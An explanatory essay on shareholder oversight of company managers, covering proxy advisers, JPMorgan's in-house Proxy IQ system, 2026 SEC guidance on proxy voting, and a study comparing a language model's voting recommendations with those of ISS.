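# Using AI agents as shareholder representatives to monitor AI managers

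## Why shareholders need someone to watch managers for them

An AI shareholder representative is software that does part of the work of overseeing a company's managers on behalf of its shareholders. It may recommend how to vote at the company's annual meeting, cast the vote, or check the company's books. For generations, shareholders of large companies have left management to people who own little of the company, and human intermediaries were helping to oversee those managers long before anyone proposed using a language model to do it.

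### Who decides what in a listed company

A listed company splits its ownership into shares that anyone can buy on a stock exchange. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive, sets senior executives' pay and approves the largest decisions. The executives run the business from day to day. Fama and Jensen (1983) hypothesised that such organisations survive, even though the people who bear the financial risk do not take the decisions, because their contracts give directors "the ratification and monitoring of decisions" and leave executives to propose and carry them out. The shareholders have to check the directors, and can mostly do so only once a year.

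Shareholders vote at the annual meeting. Few attend in person; most vote by proxy, which means someone else casts their vote on their behalf or as they instruct. The ballot usually covers the election of directors, the choice of auditor and, in the United States, an advisory vote on executive pay known as "say-on-pay". Shareholders can also put forward their own resolutions, called shareholder proposals, which management usually opposes. The *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* explains that a federal rule requires American companies to disclose eligible proposals in the proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the meeting. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, proposed dropping that rule. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the matter to state law and each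 company's governing documents.

Management wins most of these votes comfortably. Tae, Callan and Donowitz of Broadridge, which processes most of the ballots, report in *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments and Important Trends in Proxy Voting* that directors received an average of 91.8% of the votes in the 2025 season and pay packages 87.5%. Shareholder proposals averaged 27.9% support in 2026, according to Broadridge data reported by Randall (2026) in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*.

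Most shares do not belong directly to the people whose money bought them. According to *Proxy Voting Statistics & Trends* (Morrison, 2025), institutions such as pension and mutual funds held 71% of shares in 2025, and individual ("retail") investors held 29%. A saver pays into a fund, the fund buys shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, and the fund's manager decides how to vote them. Some funds now offer pass-through voting, which lets investors decide how the fund votes their part of its shares. Vanguard (2026), which runs one of the largest such programmes, counted more than half a million participants this year. Each participant picks a voting policy from a menu for the fund to apply, rather than voting company by company.

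### What the distance costs

Economists call the person for whom something is done the principal, and whoever does it the agent. A shareholder is a principal and a chief executive an agent. A fund manager is both at once, agent to the savers and principal to the companies. The loss that principals suffer because their agents have other aims, or know more, is the agency cost. Jensen and Meckling (1976), whose definition TheoryHub's *Agency costs* reproduces, made it the sum of three amounts:

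- monitoring expenditure, which the principal pays to watch the agent (an audit, or the hours it takes to read a proxy statement);
- bonding expenditure, which the agent pays to reassure the principal;
- the residual loss, meaning whatever the conflict of interest still costs after all that, such as a takeover that enlarges the chief executive's domain and shrinks the share price.

Under this definition, monitoring is itself a cost, so a principal should pay for more of it only while each extra dollar reduces the other costs by more than a dollar, even if that leaves oversight imperfect. A sole owner can make that calculation, but a million owners, each with a tiny stake, cannot make it jointly without some arrangement for sharing the cost.

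Suppose a woman owns $5,000 of a company worth $50 billion, and a better result in some vote would add 1% to the company's value. She would gain $50. To find out which result is better, she has to read the proxy statement and probably much more. If she values her time at $20 an hour, three hours of reading costs her $60, which is already more than she would gain. Her vote also won't decide the result, since she holds one ten-millionth of the shares. Even if she had a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding it, which is generous, her expected gain would be five cents. Yet the better result is worth $500 million to all the owners together. They would all like somebody to do the reading, but none of them has a reason to do it.

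*SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) uses the usual name for this, "rational apathy", and reports that retail investors vote about 30% of their shares and institutions about 77%. Broadridge's own figures for 2025 are 28% and 76.6%, and Tae and colleagues call the retail number the lowest in nine years. Retail investors voted 2 billion more shares in 2026 than the year before, which Randall describes as stepping up, but they also owned 6 billion more. The increase in votes is about a third of the increase in shares owned, which is close to the old voting rate, so the growth seems to come more from larger holdings than from a change of habit.

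Exxon Mobil, the oil company, is an unusually clear example. Retail investors make up 40% of its shareholder base, and Axios' *Exxon's auto-vote plan may blunt activism* (2025) reports that the company hears from only a quarter of them. Exxon blamed the time it takes to read all the proposals, according to a press report reproduced in Follow This' *SEC allows Exxon plan to limit shareholder activism*. The company had an interest in giving that explanation, since it wanted permission to collect the unused votes for its board, but the explanation is consistent with the arithmetic.

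A fund has more to gain, though less than one might expect. If it owns 5% of the same company, its stake is worth $2.5 billion, and a 1% gain adds $25 million for the fund's savers. If the fund manager charges them 0.1% a year, its own annual income rises by $25,000, and it has thousands of other votes to cast.

Regulation therefore prompts much of the monitoring that incentives do not. Since 2003 the SEC has required investment advisers that vote for clients to adopt written voting policies in the clients' interest, and mutual funds to publish their votes. *Optional Shareholder Voting*, a 2026 working paper, studies managers who can choose whether to vote, including hedge funds and private-wealth firms, and finds that only 44% of them vote on executive pay. These managers either don't vote or side with management when their positions are small, but when their positions are large they back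 management 4 percentage points less often than mutual funds do. Their effort grows with their stake, much as the example of the woman with $5,000 would suggest.

### The firms that read the ballots

Shareholders can share the cost of monitoring by using a proxy adviser, a firm that reads each proxy statement and sells many investors its recommendations on how to vote. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) describes a near-duopoly in which two firms hold over 90% of the American market. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), founded in 1985, has more than 3,000 clients, and Glass Lewis, which entered the market in 2003, has about 1,300. Both began with research and now handle voting too. They fill in a client's ballot according to their recommendation and can submit it without further action by the client.

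Shareholder votes differ a good deal depending on what proxy advisers recommend. Carter, Carlock and colleagues, in *Staying Alive*, compared the ballots at large American companies in the first half of 2026. Pay packages that ISS opposed received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, and directors it opposed received 12.6 points less. These gaps do not show that the advice caused the votes, since ISS may oppose packages that investors would have disliked anyway. Lux and colleagues think the advice does influence votes, and cite a comparison by Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2022). When ISS opposed management, institutional support fell by 50.7 points and retail support by only 1.8. Most retail investors never see ISS's advice, so they serve as a rough control group. The few who vote may be loyal to management and support a bad proposal whatever ISS recommends, but loyalty alone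 can't easily explain a difference of nearly 49 points.

The influence is weakest among the largest fund managers, which have their own research staff. ISS backed over 70% of shareholder proposals in the 2016 and 2017 seasons, while four of the biggest managers backed between 14% and 33%. A recommendation against a resolution also doesn't usually change the outcome. In 2025 ISS opposed roughly 12% of pay resolutions at the 3,000 largest American companies, and only 1% failed. Funds Europe reports the 1% figure alongside ISS's insistence that it issues "recommendations, not dictates".

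Robo-voting is the practice of following the adviser automatically. Estimates of its extent vary with the definition:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Rose, cited by Lux and colleagues | Institutions matching ISS or Glass Lewis at least 99.5% of the time in 2020 | 114, managing $5 trillion |
| ACCF, a think tank critical of the advisers | Asset managers matching ISS more than 95% of the time | 175, managing over $5 trillion |
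| Souther and Lee, writing for ECGI, a corporate-governance institute | Mutual funds that outsource voting entirely to ISS | roughly 25% |

Meeting the 95% threshold doesn't prove much, because about 95% of ballot items are routine ones on which everybody agrees. A fund could vote against ISS's recommendations on nearly every contested item and still come close to 95% agreement. Rose's threshold is far stricter, because it allows disagreement on at most one contested item in ten.

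Matching votes to the standard advice can also mistake automatic votes for independent judgement. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) uses Glass Lewis's internal records, which show whether a fund submitted each ballot by hand or let it go through automatically. About 80% of the funds had written their own voting policy for Glass Lewis to apply, and the resulting advice differed from the standard advice on over 20% of ballots. On environmental, social and governance proposals, these funds' automatic votes differed from the standard advice up to half the time. Nobody at the fund looked at the proposal before such a vote, although the fund had chosen the rule that decided it. Compared with other funds, those with custom policies also concentrated their manual votes more heavily on contested meetings, which is roughly what a sensible principal with little time ought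 to do.

These records also weaken the common complaint that the advisers push one philosophy on everybody. Lux and colleagues illustrate it with AtriCure, a medical-device company that in 2024 asked shareholders to shield its officers from some lawsuits. ISS recommended voting for the proposal, while Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. They write that Glass Lewis applied that one view to all its clients. If four funds in five had their own policies, this claim is overstated, because it could be true only of clients on the standard policy. Hu and colleagues found that funds are more likely to write their own policy when they consistently disagree with the standard one or hold shares in many companies, so those that keep the standard policy tend to share its views or have smaller portfolios. Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing standard recommendations from the 2027 season.

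The complaint about conflicts of interest is harder to dismiss. ISS sells consulting services to the same companies whose ballots it judges, and the SEC noted as early as 2010 that a company might buy the consulting in the hope of better recommendations. ISS answers that a "firewall" separates the two businesses. Souther and Lee write in their ECGI article that Glass Lewis sells consulting too, and that the advisers do not disclose their consulting clients, so outsiders can hardly check whether the consulting affects recommendations. No one has shown that companies buy favorable recommendations this way, but the possibility gives investors a reason to look into the advisers they hired to save themselves the work of studying companies. Daly (2026), the SEC official in charge of investment management, also objects in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* that the advisers sway companies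 "without having to buy a single share of stock". He concedes that the SEC's past guidance helped bring this about by letting fund managers treat hired advice as legal cover.

### Title, control and software

Legal title is the law's recognition that an asset is yours, while effective control is the power to change what is done with it. The woman with $5,000 of shares has clear legal rights but almost no control. A fund that robo-votes on the standard policy has title to its shares and the formal right to vote them, but the adviser's policy determines how they are voted. The fund could take back control at any time, but until it does, its votes will follow the adviser's views even if its savers change their minds.

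An AI-assisted manager is a human executive who relies on AI for forecasts, drafting or analysis. Such executives are common as of late 2026. An AI manager is a system that makes the business decisions itself, and it exists only in trials and small ventures. One obstacle is company law. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Shareholders can vote down an AI-assisted manager's pay or replace the board that hired him. An AI manager draws no salary, and the person for shareholders to hold to account is whoever configured it.

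An AI monitor is any AI system that oversees managers on behalf of owners. An AI adviser recommends how to vote but leaves the voting to a person or firm, while an AI voting agent decides how to vote and casts the votes itself. Other monitors audit accounts or supervise operations. Large investors have begun to use AI monitors. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm cut its ties with proxy advisers, and Wells Fargo announced a similar break, both in favour of AI-driven platforms.

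The calculation above shows why an AI monitor is attractive. If an AI can read a proxy statement for cents, saving the shareholder hours of work, even a five-cent expected gain may justify the reading. But cheap reading does not by itself give the owner control, and the record of the human advisers suggests four questions to ask about any AI monitor.

1. Who sets its instructions? A client on Glass Lewis's standard policy opposed AtriCure's proposal whatever the client itself thought about lawsuits against officers.
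2. Where does its information come from? Much of what a proxy adviser reads is the proxy statement, and management writes most of that.
3. Would the owner notice a wrong decision? A fund that submits its ballots automatically finds a mistake only if it goes looking, and a language model can give fluent reasons for a bad vote as easily as for a good one.
4. Could the owner reverse the decision, or dismiss the monitor? An owner can usually change a proxy vote until the polls close, and not afterwards. Dismissal depends on having somewhere else to go, and for most clients of ISS that has meant Glass Lewis.

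## JPMorgan's Proxy IQ and the duty that stays with the fund manager

Proxy IQ is an in-house AI system that replaced outside proxy advisers at JPMorgan's asset-management arm for votes at American companies. JPMorgan described it in a memo that reached the press on 7 January 2026. The bank called the change an industry first, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). The savers in JPMorgan's funds chose neither the old advisers nor the new system.

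### What JPMorgan announced

The unit manages more than $7 trillion and votes shares in thousands of companies. Romanek's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* reproduces part of the Wall Street Journal's story on the memo. Under the plan, Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to the portfolio managers who run each fund. The portfolio managers still decide how to vote, so Proxy IQ is an AI adviser rather than a voting agent.

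JPMorgan broke with the proxy advisers in stages. Banking Dive reports that it had planned to remove their recommendations from its voting systems by the end of 2024. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), published in April, confirms that the firm's staff no longer saw those recommendations in the 2025 season. JPMorgan kept paying outside advisers for another year to read filings and supply research and data, work that AI has now taken over.

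JPMorgan's two accounts of the software don't quite match. According to the Journal's summary of the memo, the AI makes recommendations, but in the April report the firm wrote only that it uses AI to assess filings, aggregate data and summarise research. The system may well both summarise and recommend. The difference matters because a portfolio manager can simply accept a recommendation, whereas he has to draw his own conclusion from a summary.

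The memo also covers only American meetings, about 3,000 of the 10,182 (three in ten) at which JPMorgan voted worldwide in 2025. Since 1 April 2026 the firm has used no outside proxy adviser's research or data for its US votes, except where it has a conflict of interest or a rule obliges it to delegate the vote.

The appeal of Proxy IQ comes from the workload. In 2025 JPMorgan voted on 100,672 proposals with a specialist team of 31, or roughly 3,200 proposals per specialist and 13 every working day. Most proposals are routine, and portfolio managers and analysts share the work. Still, nobody can read a long proxy statement properly at that pace, and the volume also limits how carefully anyone can check what an AI has read for them.

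### What JPMorgan has not disclosed

Neither the published extracts from the memo nor the April account of the change names the model behind Proxy IQ. JPMorgan publishes its voting guidelines and says all its votes are consistent with them, but outsiders can't see the instructions that turn those guidelines into a recommendation on a particular ballot. The firm also hasn't disclosed an error rate, how often portfolio managers overrule the system, or what happens to a ballot if the portfolio manager does nothing.

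The last of these may matter most, because if a recommendation becomes a vote unless somebody objects, a busy portfolio manager is in the same position as a fund that automatically submits the ballot its proxy adviser filled in.

The rate at which portfolio managers overrule recommendations would be useful to know but hard to interpret. If they accepted 99.9% of recommendations, that could mean the recommendations are excellent or that nobody is checking them. To find out which, JPMorgan would need to look for mistakes independently and see how many its people had caught.

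That takes more checking than one might guess. Suppose Proxy IQ summarises 3,000 pay packages and gets 30 of them, or 1%, materially wrong. Staff then compare a random 5% of the summaries, 150, with the original filings. On average they will find one or two of the 30 bad summaries, but there is about a one in five chance that they find none and conclude that the system makes no mistakes. These figures are invented, but any firm that relies on spot checks faces the same difficulty.

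The published number of split votes gives some indirect evidence about human judgement before the change. In 2025 JPMorgan's funds voted some shares one way and some the other on 2,198 proposals, 1,769 of them in the Americas. These included votes on executive pay at Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. Some splits probably reflect clients' own guidelines, but others must come from portfolio managers who disagreed. If the managers all now start from one AI recommendation, splits in the Americas may become rarer. A sharp fall would suggest that the software is effectively deciding the votes.

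### The 2026 voting season

JPMorgan's April report stops at December 2025, so it covers no vote that Proxy IQ could have influenced under the new arrangement. If the firm keeps to its timetable, it will publish its summary of 2026 next spring. The baseline for comparison is 2025, when the firm opposed management or abstained on about 10.5% of all proposals and voted against 15% of management's pay proposals.

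A change in those percentages wouldn't by itself be strong evidence about the AI. According to *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the ten largest fund managers, including JPMorgan, supported management's resolutions more than the market average in each of the three years to 2025, and their support rose every year. If JPMorgan supported management more in 2026, it may just have been continuing that trend. A fairer test would compare its American votes with those of the other nine managers on the same ballots and check whether the gap had changed since 2025.

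*Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026), a March article from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, warned that votes could become harder to forecast as managers left the advisers. But the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that the results largely continued established patterns, with strong support for directors and executive pay. Support still differed sharply between the items ISS favored and those it opposed. One would expect this if the manager that left had already been ignoring the recommendations.

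Other firms are making similar changes, though not all are replacing advisers with AI. Wells Fargo dropped ISS for an internal platform that uses technology from Broadridge, the ballot processor. The advisers are adopting AI too. Glass Lewis merged in September with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company, and *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026) reports that the merged firm will combine voting research with AI. A fund manager that stays with a proxy adviser may therefore still end up taking advice from an AI system, but one it controls less than one it runs itself.

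Wider adoption could lead to shared error, a mistake that two AI systems both make because they have similar training or inputs. Two fund managers' in-house systems may misread the same clause in a pay plan if both run on the same company's model and read the same proxy statement, even though the managers appear independent. JPMorgan has not named its model, so outsiders cannot judge how likely this is.

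### The executive order and Daly's speech

On 11 December 2025, less than a month before JPMorgan's announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14366, whose title calls proxy advisers "foreign-owned and politically-motivated". The order directed the SEC to consider making them register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts. It also directed the SEC to examine whether a fund manager breaches its duty by following their advice on environmental, social or diversity questions. The order gave instructions to agencies but did not change what a fund manager owes its clients.

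Trump also asked the SEC to analyse whether fund managers who follow the same proxy adviser form a "group" under American securities law. Investors who act together may count as one, and a group with a large enough combined stake takes on extra disclosure duties and limits on trading. Asaro, Altman and Daniel, in *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices*, doubt that these managers form a group. They find it unclear how two investors could be acting in concert if neither knows how the other is voting, or even that the other exists. Their objection seems right. But if the SEC took the opposite view, the same reasoning could apply to fund managers who buy recommendations from one AI vendor. A firm that builds a system for its own use would face much less of this risk.

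Brian Daly of the SEC gave his speech on 8 January 2026, the day after the memo became public. Speaking for himself and not for the Commission, he argued that fund managers had come to vote on everything because it felt safer than abstaining, and that many had let a proxy adviser's recommendations become their default. He acknowledged that they could override the default, but said that doing so takes effort.

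He then put in what he called a plug for AI. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, which carries the full text, he imagines an agent that reviews hundreds of proxy statements against a manager's stated values and drafts recommendations "pretty much, for free". He said that AI, if done right, "enhances—not replaces—human judgment", but that people have to train such agents and review their output, and the manager has to think about transparency and auditability.

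Daly did not connect the two halves of his speech, but if a default from ISS is hard to override, so is one from a language model. It may be harder still when the firm's own management has praised the model in a memo to clients. Daly asked whether clients should worry when a manager's voting record on contested matters is nearly identical to its proxy adviser's recommendations. The same question applies to a manager whose record nearly matches its AI's recommendations, but outsiders could not make that comparison because Proxy IQ's recommendations, unlike ISS's policies, are not public.

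### The SEC's December guidance

Daly repeated his call for fund managers to talk to the SEC about voting in July, as Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) records. The Commission itself acted on 2 December 2026. Its guidance supplements an earlier text from 2019 and rests on two duties that bind any fund manager with authority to vote for clients:

- The duty of care requires the manager to understand the client's objectives reasonably well and to vote in that client's best interest.
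- The duty of loyalty requires it to disclose its conflicts of interest fully and to obtain the client's informed consent to them.

The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* also restates that, under the duty of care, a manager should conduct an investigation reasonably designed to ensure that it is not voting on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. That standard fits AI advisers well. A portfolio manager who votes on an AI's false summary of a pay plan has voted on inaccurate information, and his firm has to show that it had a reasonable way of catching such errors. Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities* points out that firms must also keep voting records so that the SEC can check compliance. A firm with an AI adviser would be wise to record the AI's recommendation with each vote.

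The guidance mainly adds permission to vote less. A manager and client may agree that the manager will not vote at all, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, describes two further options, mirror voting and pass-through voting. To see the effects, suppose a fund owns 10 million shares in a company, and the other shareholders cast 36 million votes for a pay package and 24 million against.

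| Arrangement | What happens to the fund's 10 million shares | Votes for and against, in millions | Who judges the package for the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | The manager votes them all against | 36 to 34 (51% for) | The manager, with or without AI |
| No vote | Nothing | 36 to 24 (60% for) | Nobody |
| Abstention | They count only towards the quorum | 36 to 24 (60% for) | Nobody |
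| Mirror voting | They follow the other shareholders, 6 for and 4 against | 42 to 28 (60% for) | The other shareholders |
| Pass-through voting | They follow savers' choices, say 3 for and 7 against | 39 to 31 (56% for) | The savers, usually by picking a policy |

Some companies treat an abstention as a vote against, which would lower the third figure. The SEC cites an estimate that if index funds stayed away, about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum, the minimum share of votes that must be present for a meeting to be valid. This is why a fund might abstain rather than ignore the ballot.

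A fund that abstains or mirrors other shareholders' votes doesn't need an AI adviser, because it has no judgments to make about how to vote. The SEC aimed this part of the guidance at passive strategies such as index funds, where one can argue that savers never asked to pay for research on votes. JPMorgan mostly manages funds actively, and Daly thinks active managers should generally vote on fundamental matters. Their votes also count for more if index funds stop voting. In the example, the 10 million shares would go from a seventh of the votes cast to a fifth if holders of another 20 million shares stopped voting.

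None of these options shifts responsibility for the votes a manager does cast. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said on 3 December that managers remain responsible even when they use proxy advisory firms, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). A manager is presumably no less responsible when it uses software it built itself. Atkins also urged managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice. Two advisers dominate the industry, and JPMorgan has responded by building its own.

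### Whose interests the system serves

ISS sells consulting to companies it assesses, which raises the suspicion that they can buy a better recommendation. The first argument for Proxy IQ is that JPMorgan doesn't use it to sell them anything, so it avoids this suspicion. Accountability is also simpler. When a fund follows bad advice from ISS, each can blame the other, but JPMorgan has nobody else to blame. A committee of senior executives oversees JPMorgan's voting. The heads of the investment teams are voting members, and the chief risk officer and head of compliance attend without a vote.

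However, JPMorgan has conflicts of its own. Its parent is one of the world's leading investment banks, and its clients include many large companies where JPMorgan's funds vote on executive pay. A vote against the chief executive of a banking client could lose the parent business, and savers in the funds receive none of the fees at stake. JPMorgan evidently recognises the problem, since it still brings in outsiders for conflicted votes, but it decides which votes count as conflicted. The duty of loyalty formally covers this, and a fund manager that hires a proxy adviser is supposed to review how the adviser handles conflicts. With an in-house system, the manager is reviewing itself. Jamie Dimon, who runs the parent company, has called the proxy advisers "incompetent", and they also advise shareholders on his pay.

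Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, objects that JPMorgan may be making itself the new gatekeeper of shareholder voting. This overstates the effect on the market. ISS advises thousands of clients, whereas Proxy IQ advises only JPMorgan, on votes it already controlled, so the market has become slightly less concentrated. The objection is stronger from the saver's side, because she still has no say over how her shares are voted, just as when JPMorgan used outside research.

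A fund manager and a saver can disagree in good faith. JPMorgan writes in its April report that "we cannot always reconcile our view with the views of individual clients", which is true of any firm with millions of clients. Fund managers also disagree with one another. At Welltower, a property company, 81% of the votes in May 2026 went against an $821 million pay package for the chief executive. Vanguard and Goldman Sachs supported it, while BlackRock, State Street and Fidelity did not. *The Accountability Gap* (Gaster, Falada and Weaver, 2026) reports that Vanguard backed 17 of the 25 failed pay packages on which it voted that season. The article comes from a campaigning investor group, and looking only at failed votes makes any manager who usually supports pay packages look out of step. Even so, how a saver's stake in Welltower was voted depended on which company's fund she owned, and few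 savers choose a fund for how its manager votes on executive pay.

The consent that the SEC requires doesn't close this gap, because the "client" in a mutual fund is legally the fund itself, and its board agrees with the manager on how much voting authority the manager gets. The SEC also says that a client's consent can sometimes be implicit. So JPMorgan can meet every requirement for using Proxy IQ without any saver knowing it exists. A saver who finds out and dislikes how it votes can sell her shares in the fund, though she may owe tax, but she can't keep them and opt out of the AI.

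Pass-through voting would let her do roughly that. Torrenzano wants Dimon and the heads of four other large managers to offer it in all their funds, and more than 900 funds across the industry did so in the year to June 2026, up from about 400. At Vanguard the option covers about $4 trillion of assets, but by the end of July savers with only $151.3 billion, a little under 4%, had used it. Of the money whose owners chose a policy, 38% went to one that follows the company's board and 28% to the funds' own, so the votes for about two-thirds of it followed either the managers being monitored or the fund manager already monitoring them.

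## An AI adviser that applies published voting guidelines

Outsiders can't tell whether Proxy IQ follows JPMorgan's voting guidelines. ISS is easier to check because it publishes its guidelines every year and for a long time sold researchers a record of its recommendations. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave a language model ISS's guidelines, asked it how to vote on thousands of shareholder proposals, and compared its answers with ISS's actual recommendations.

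In an early experiment, described in *Can ChatGPT Personalize Index Funds' Voting Decisions?*, Wang tested GPT-4 in 2023 on a single ballot, the seven items at Bank of America's 2022 meeting. GPT-4 recommended voting for all three shareholder proposals that the board opposed. A second, specially trained model recommended voting against one of the three, on fossil-fuel finance, but when Wang asked why, it gave arguments for the proposal.

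### What the model read

Lee and Souther used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a publicly downloadable model that Meta released in December 2024. For each proposal, they gave the model the resolution, the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's reply. They instructed it to act as an analyst at a proxy advisory firm, use only information from before the date of the proxy statement, and answer "For" or "Against" without an explanation. In a second run, they added ISS's guideline for that type of proposal to the prompt, with ISS's name removed. They turned off randomness in the model's output, so the same prompt always produces the same answer.

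The sample has 5,185 proposals at American companies from February 2009 to the end of 2021, and 4,566 of them match a published guideline. The sample ends in 2021 because ISS then stopped selling the data to academics, as Souther explained in The Deal's *AI’s Ability to Predict Proposal Outcomes Signals Sea Change* (2025). Lee and Souther left out director elections and pay votes. With shareholder proposals, the model can read both sides' arguments. Managers opposed 98% of these proposals, so ISS is nearly always siding with management when it recommends a vote against one.

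### How often it agreed with ISS

Giving Llama ISS's voting guidelines did not increase its agreement with ISS. On proposals covered by a guideline, Llama agreed with ISS 75.6% of the time without the guidelines and 75% with them. Across all proposals, its agreement without the guidelines was 71.7%. That figure is lower because it includes 619 proposals for which ISS had no guideline, and Llama agreed with ISS on only 42.8% of those.

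Llama's 75% agreement rate is also lower than the 80.3% it would have reached by always answering "For", because ISS supported that share of the proposals that had a guideline. If Llama had given the same number of "For" answers at random, it would have agreed with ISS about 69% of the time. Its answers do contain some information, since ISS opposed 36% of the proposals on which Llama answered "Against" and 16% of the rest.

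Agreement depends heavily on how firm the guideline is:

| What ISS's guideline tells it to do | Proposals | ISS recommended "For" | Llama agreed with ISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for, no exceptions | 617 | 77% | 77% |
| Vote for, with listed exceptions | 406 | 93% | 84% |
| Generally vote for | 2,232 | 86% | 79% |
| Decide case by case | 1,205 | 74% | 62% |
| Vote against, always or generally | 106 | 6% | 94% |

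A case-by-case guideline lists factors for ISS to weigh without committing it to either side. The model does badly on these partly because it often lacks the facts. In 2012 shareholders of Abbott Laboratories, a healthcare company, voted on whether senior executives should have to keep most of their shares until retirement. One factor in ISS's guideline was whether the company already had a rigorous ownership rule, meaning one that required shares worth at least ten times the chief executive's salary. Abbott's board replied that its chief executive had to own 175,000 shares, but the prompt gives neither his salary nor the share price, which an ISS analyst could look up. Llama and ISS agreed on 49.6% of the 121 proposals of this type, compared with 99.5% of 189 proposals to put every director up for election each year, which need little research.

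The first row of the table shows that ISS opposed 143 proposals that it should have supported without exception under its own guidelines. Lee and Souther take this as ISS contradicting its published policy, and they may be right. But 139 of the 143 date from 2010 to 2012, when ISS had more than 20 such guidelines a year, compared with three or fewer in every other year. ISS may have written shorter guidelines in those years and left the exceptions unstated.

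The choice of model matters more than the guidelines did for Llama. Lee and Souther repeated the exercise with Qwen3, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without guidelines, Qwen3 recommended voting for only 8% of proposals, against Llama's 87%. Adding the guidelines raised its agreement with ISS from 31.7% to 66.3%, so they can change a model's votes considerably. They probably made less difference to Llama because it already favoured most proposals, as ISS did.

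### More discretion for ISS

ISS's guidelines have become vaguer. Of those it applied to the sampled proposals, 12.5% were case-by-case in 2012, 42% in 2013 and just over 45% in 2021, though the share was already 29% in 2009. The share of proposals under case-by-case guidelines rose less, to 27% in 2021, because many proposals fall under a few popular guidelines that still lean towards a vote for or against. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *AI Might Make a Great Proxy Adviser* (2025), an earlier summary of the study, put the 2021 share of guidelines at nearly 60%, but it counted every guideline with conditions attached as case-by-case.

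There are good reasons for the shift towards discretion. Fixed rules treat well-run and badly run companies alike, which is a standard complaint about proxy advisers. But discretion makes it harder for clients to tell whether ISS based a recommendation on judgement or favouritism.

### Does the model know what shareholders want?

Shareholder votes are one way to compare ISS and Llama where they disagree. Among proposals that ISS backed, average support was 40.2% when Llama also answered "For" and 33.9% when it didn't. Among proposals that ISS opposed, average support was 12.9% when Llama answered "For" and 9.2% when it didn't.

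Much of this gap reflects differences between types of proposal. When Lee and Souther hold ISS's recommendation and the characteristics of the company and sponsor constant, an AI "For" is associated with 4.7 points more support. The figure falls to 1.3 points when they also compare only proposals of the same type. A "For" from ISS is associated with about 20 points more support. Among mutual funds that often depart from ISS's advice, the figure for an AI "For" is similar, at 1.4 points, so robo-voting alone doesn't explain the result.

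The ECGI article calls the AI recommendation "more predictive of eventual shareholder support than a positive ISS recommendation alone". The figures support only the claim that knowing both recommendations predicts the vote slightly better than knowing just ISS's. They don't show that the AI's recommendation predicts the vote better than ISS's, though readers could easily take the quotation that way.

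### The consultant test

The advisers don't name their consulting clients, so Lee and Souther looked for signs of influence at companies whose proxy statements disclose that they hired an outside governance consultant. These companies accounted for 507 of the 4,566 proposals. Such consultants often lobby the advisers. If the lobbying works, ISS should side with management at these companies more often than its guidelines imply.

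The model estimates what the guidelines suggest. The telling disagreement, an AI "For" with an ISS "Against", occurred on 19.9% of proposals where the company disclosed a consultant and 12.3% of other proposals. The opposite disagreement, where ISS was more favourable to shareholders, was slightly less common at companies with a consultant. The gap in the first kind of disagreement remains at 7 to 9 points when Lee and Souther control for differences between companies, mostly by comparing a company with itself in years with and without a consultant. It also remains when they give the model the following year's guidelines, in case a consultant had persuaded ISS to change its policy and ISS had not yet published the change.

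Lee and Souther rightly don't call this proof of influence. The companies rarely name the consultant, who may have no connection with ISS's consulting business. Companies that hire a consultant are also likely to be fighting the proposal in other ways, and they do write longer replies to shareholders. The consultant may also have helped honestly, by getting the company to fix the problem or by pointing ISS to facts the model didn't have. The Abbott case shows how much such facts can matter.

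The evidence from Glass Lewis is weaker still. The same gap appears in the simple comparison, 31.2% against 25.9%, but nearly disappears after adding controls. The Glass Lewis sample is less than half the size of the ISS sample, so this doesn't refute the ISS result. Lee and Souther also cite Li (2016), which found that ISS became more critical of a company's management after Glass Lewis started covering that company. Glass Lewis sold no consulting at the time. These findings justify asking ISS for its client list, but not accusing it of selling recommendations.

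### Whether the model remembers the answers

Llama came out three years after the last vote in the sample, so its training data could have included information about any of the votes. An AI adviser voting on next year's ballot would not have that information. If memorization explains the results, they provide little evidence of how well the method would work in practice.

Lee and Souther reply that the prompt tells the model to ignore later information, and that ISS's recommendations are mostly behind a paywall, so few would have been in the training data. They also removed the names of all organisations from the texts, and agreement with ISS rose slightly, to 73.3% without guidelines and 76.1% with them. If Llama had been recalling recommendations by company, agreement should have fallen.

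This is fairly convincing for agreement with ISS. A model that remembered ISS's recommendations ought to do better than one that always answers "For" anyway. But in their abstract on ECGI's website, Lee and Souther also attribute the agreement to the model's "rule application", which is hard to accept because Llama agreed just as often without the rules.

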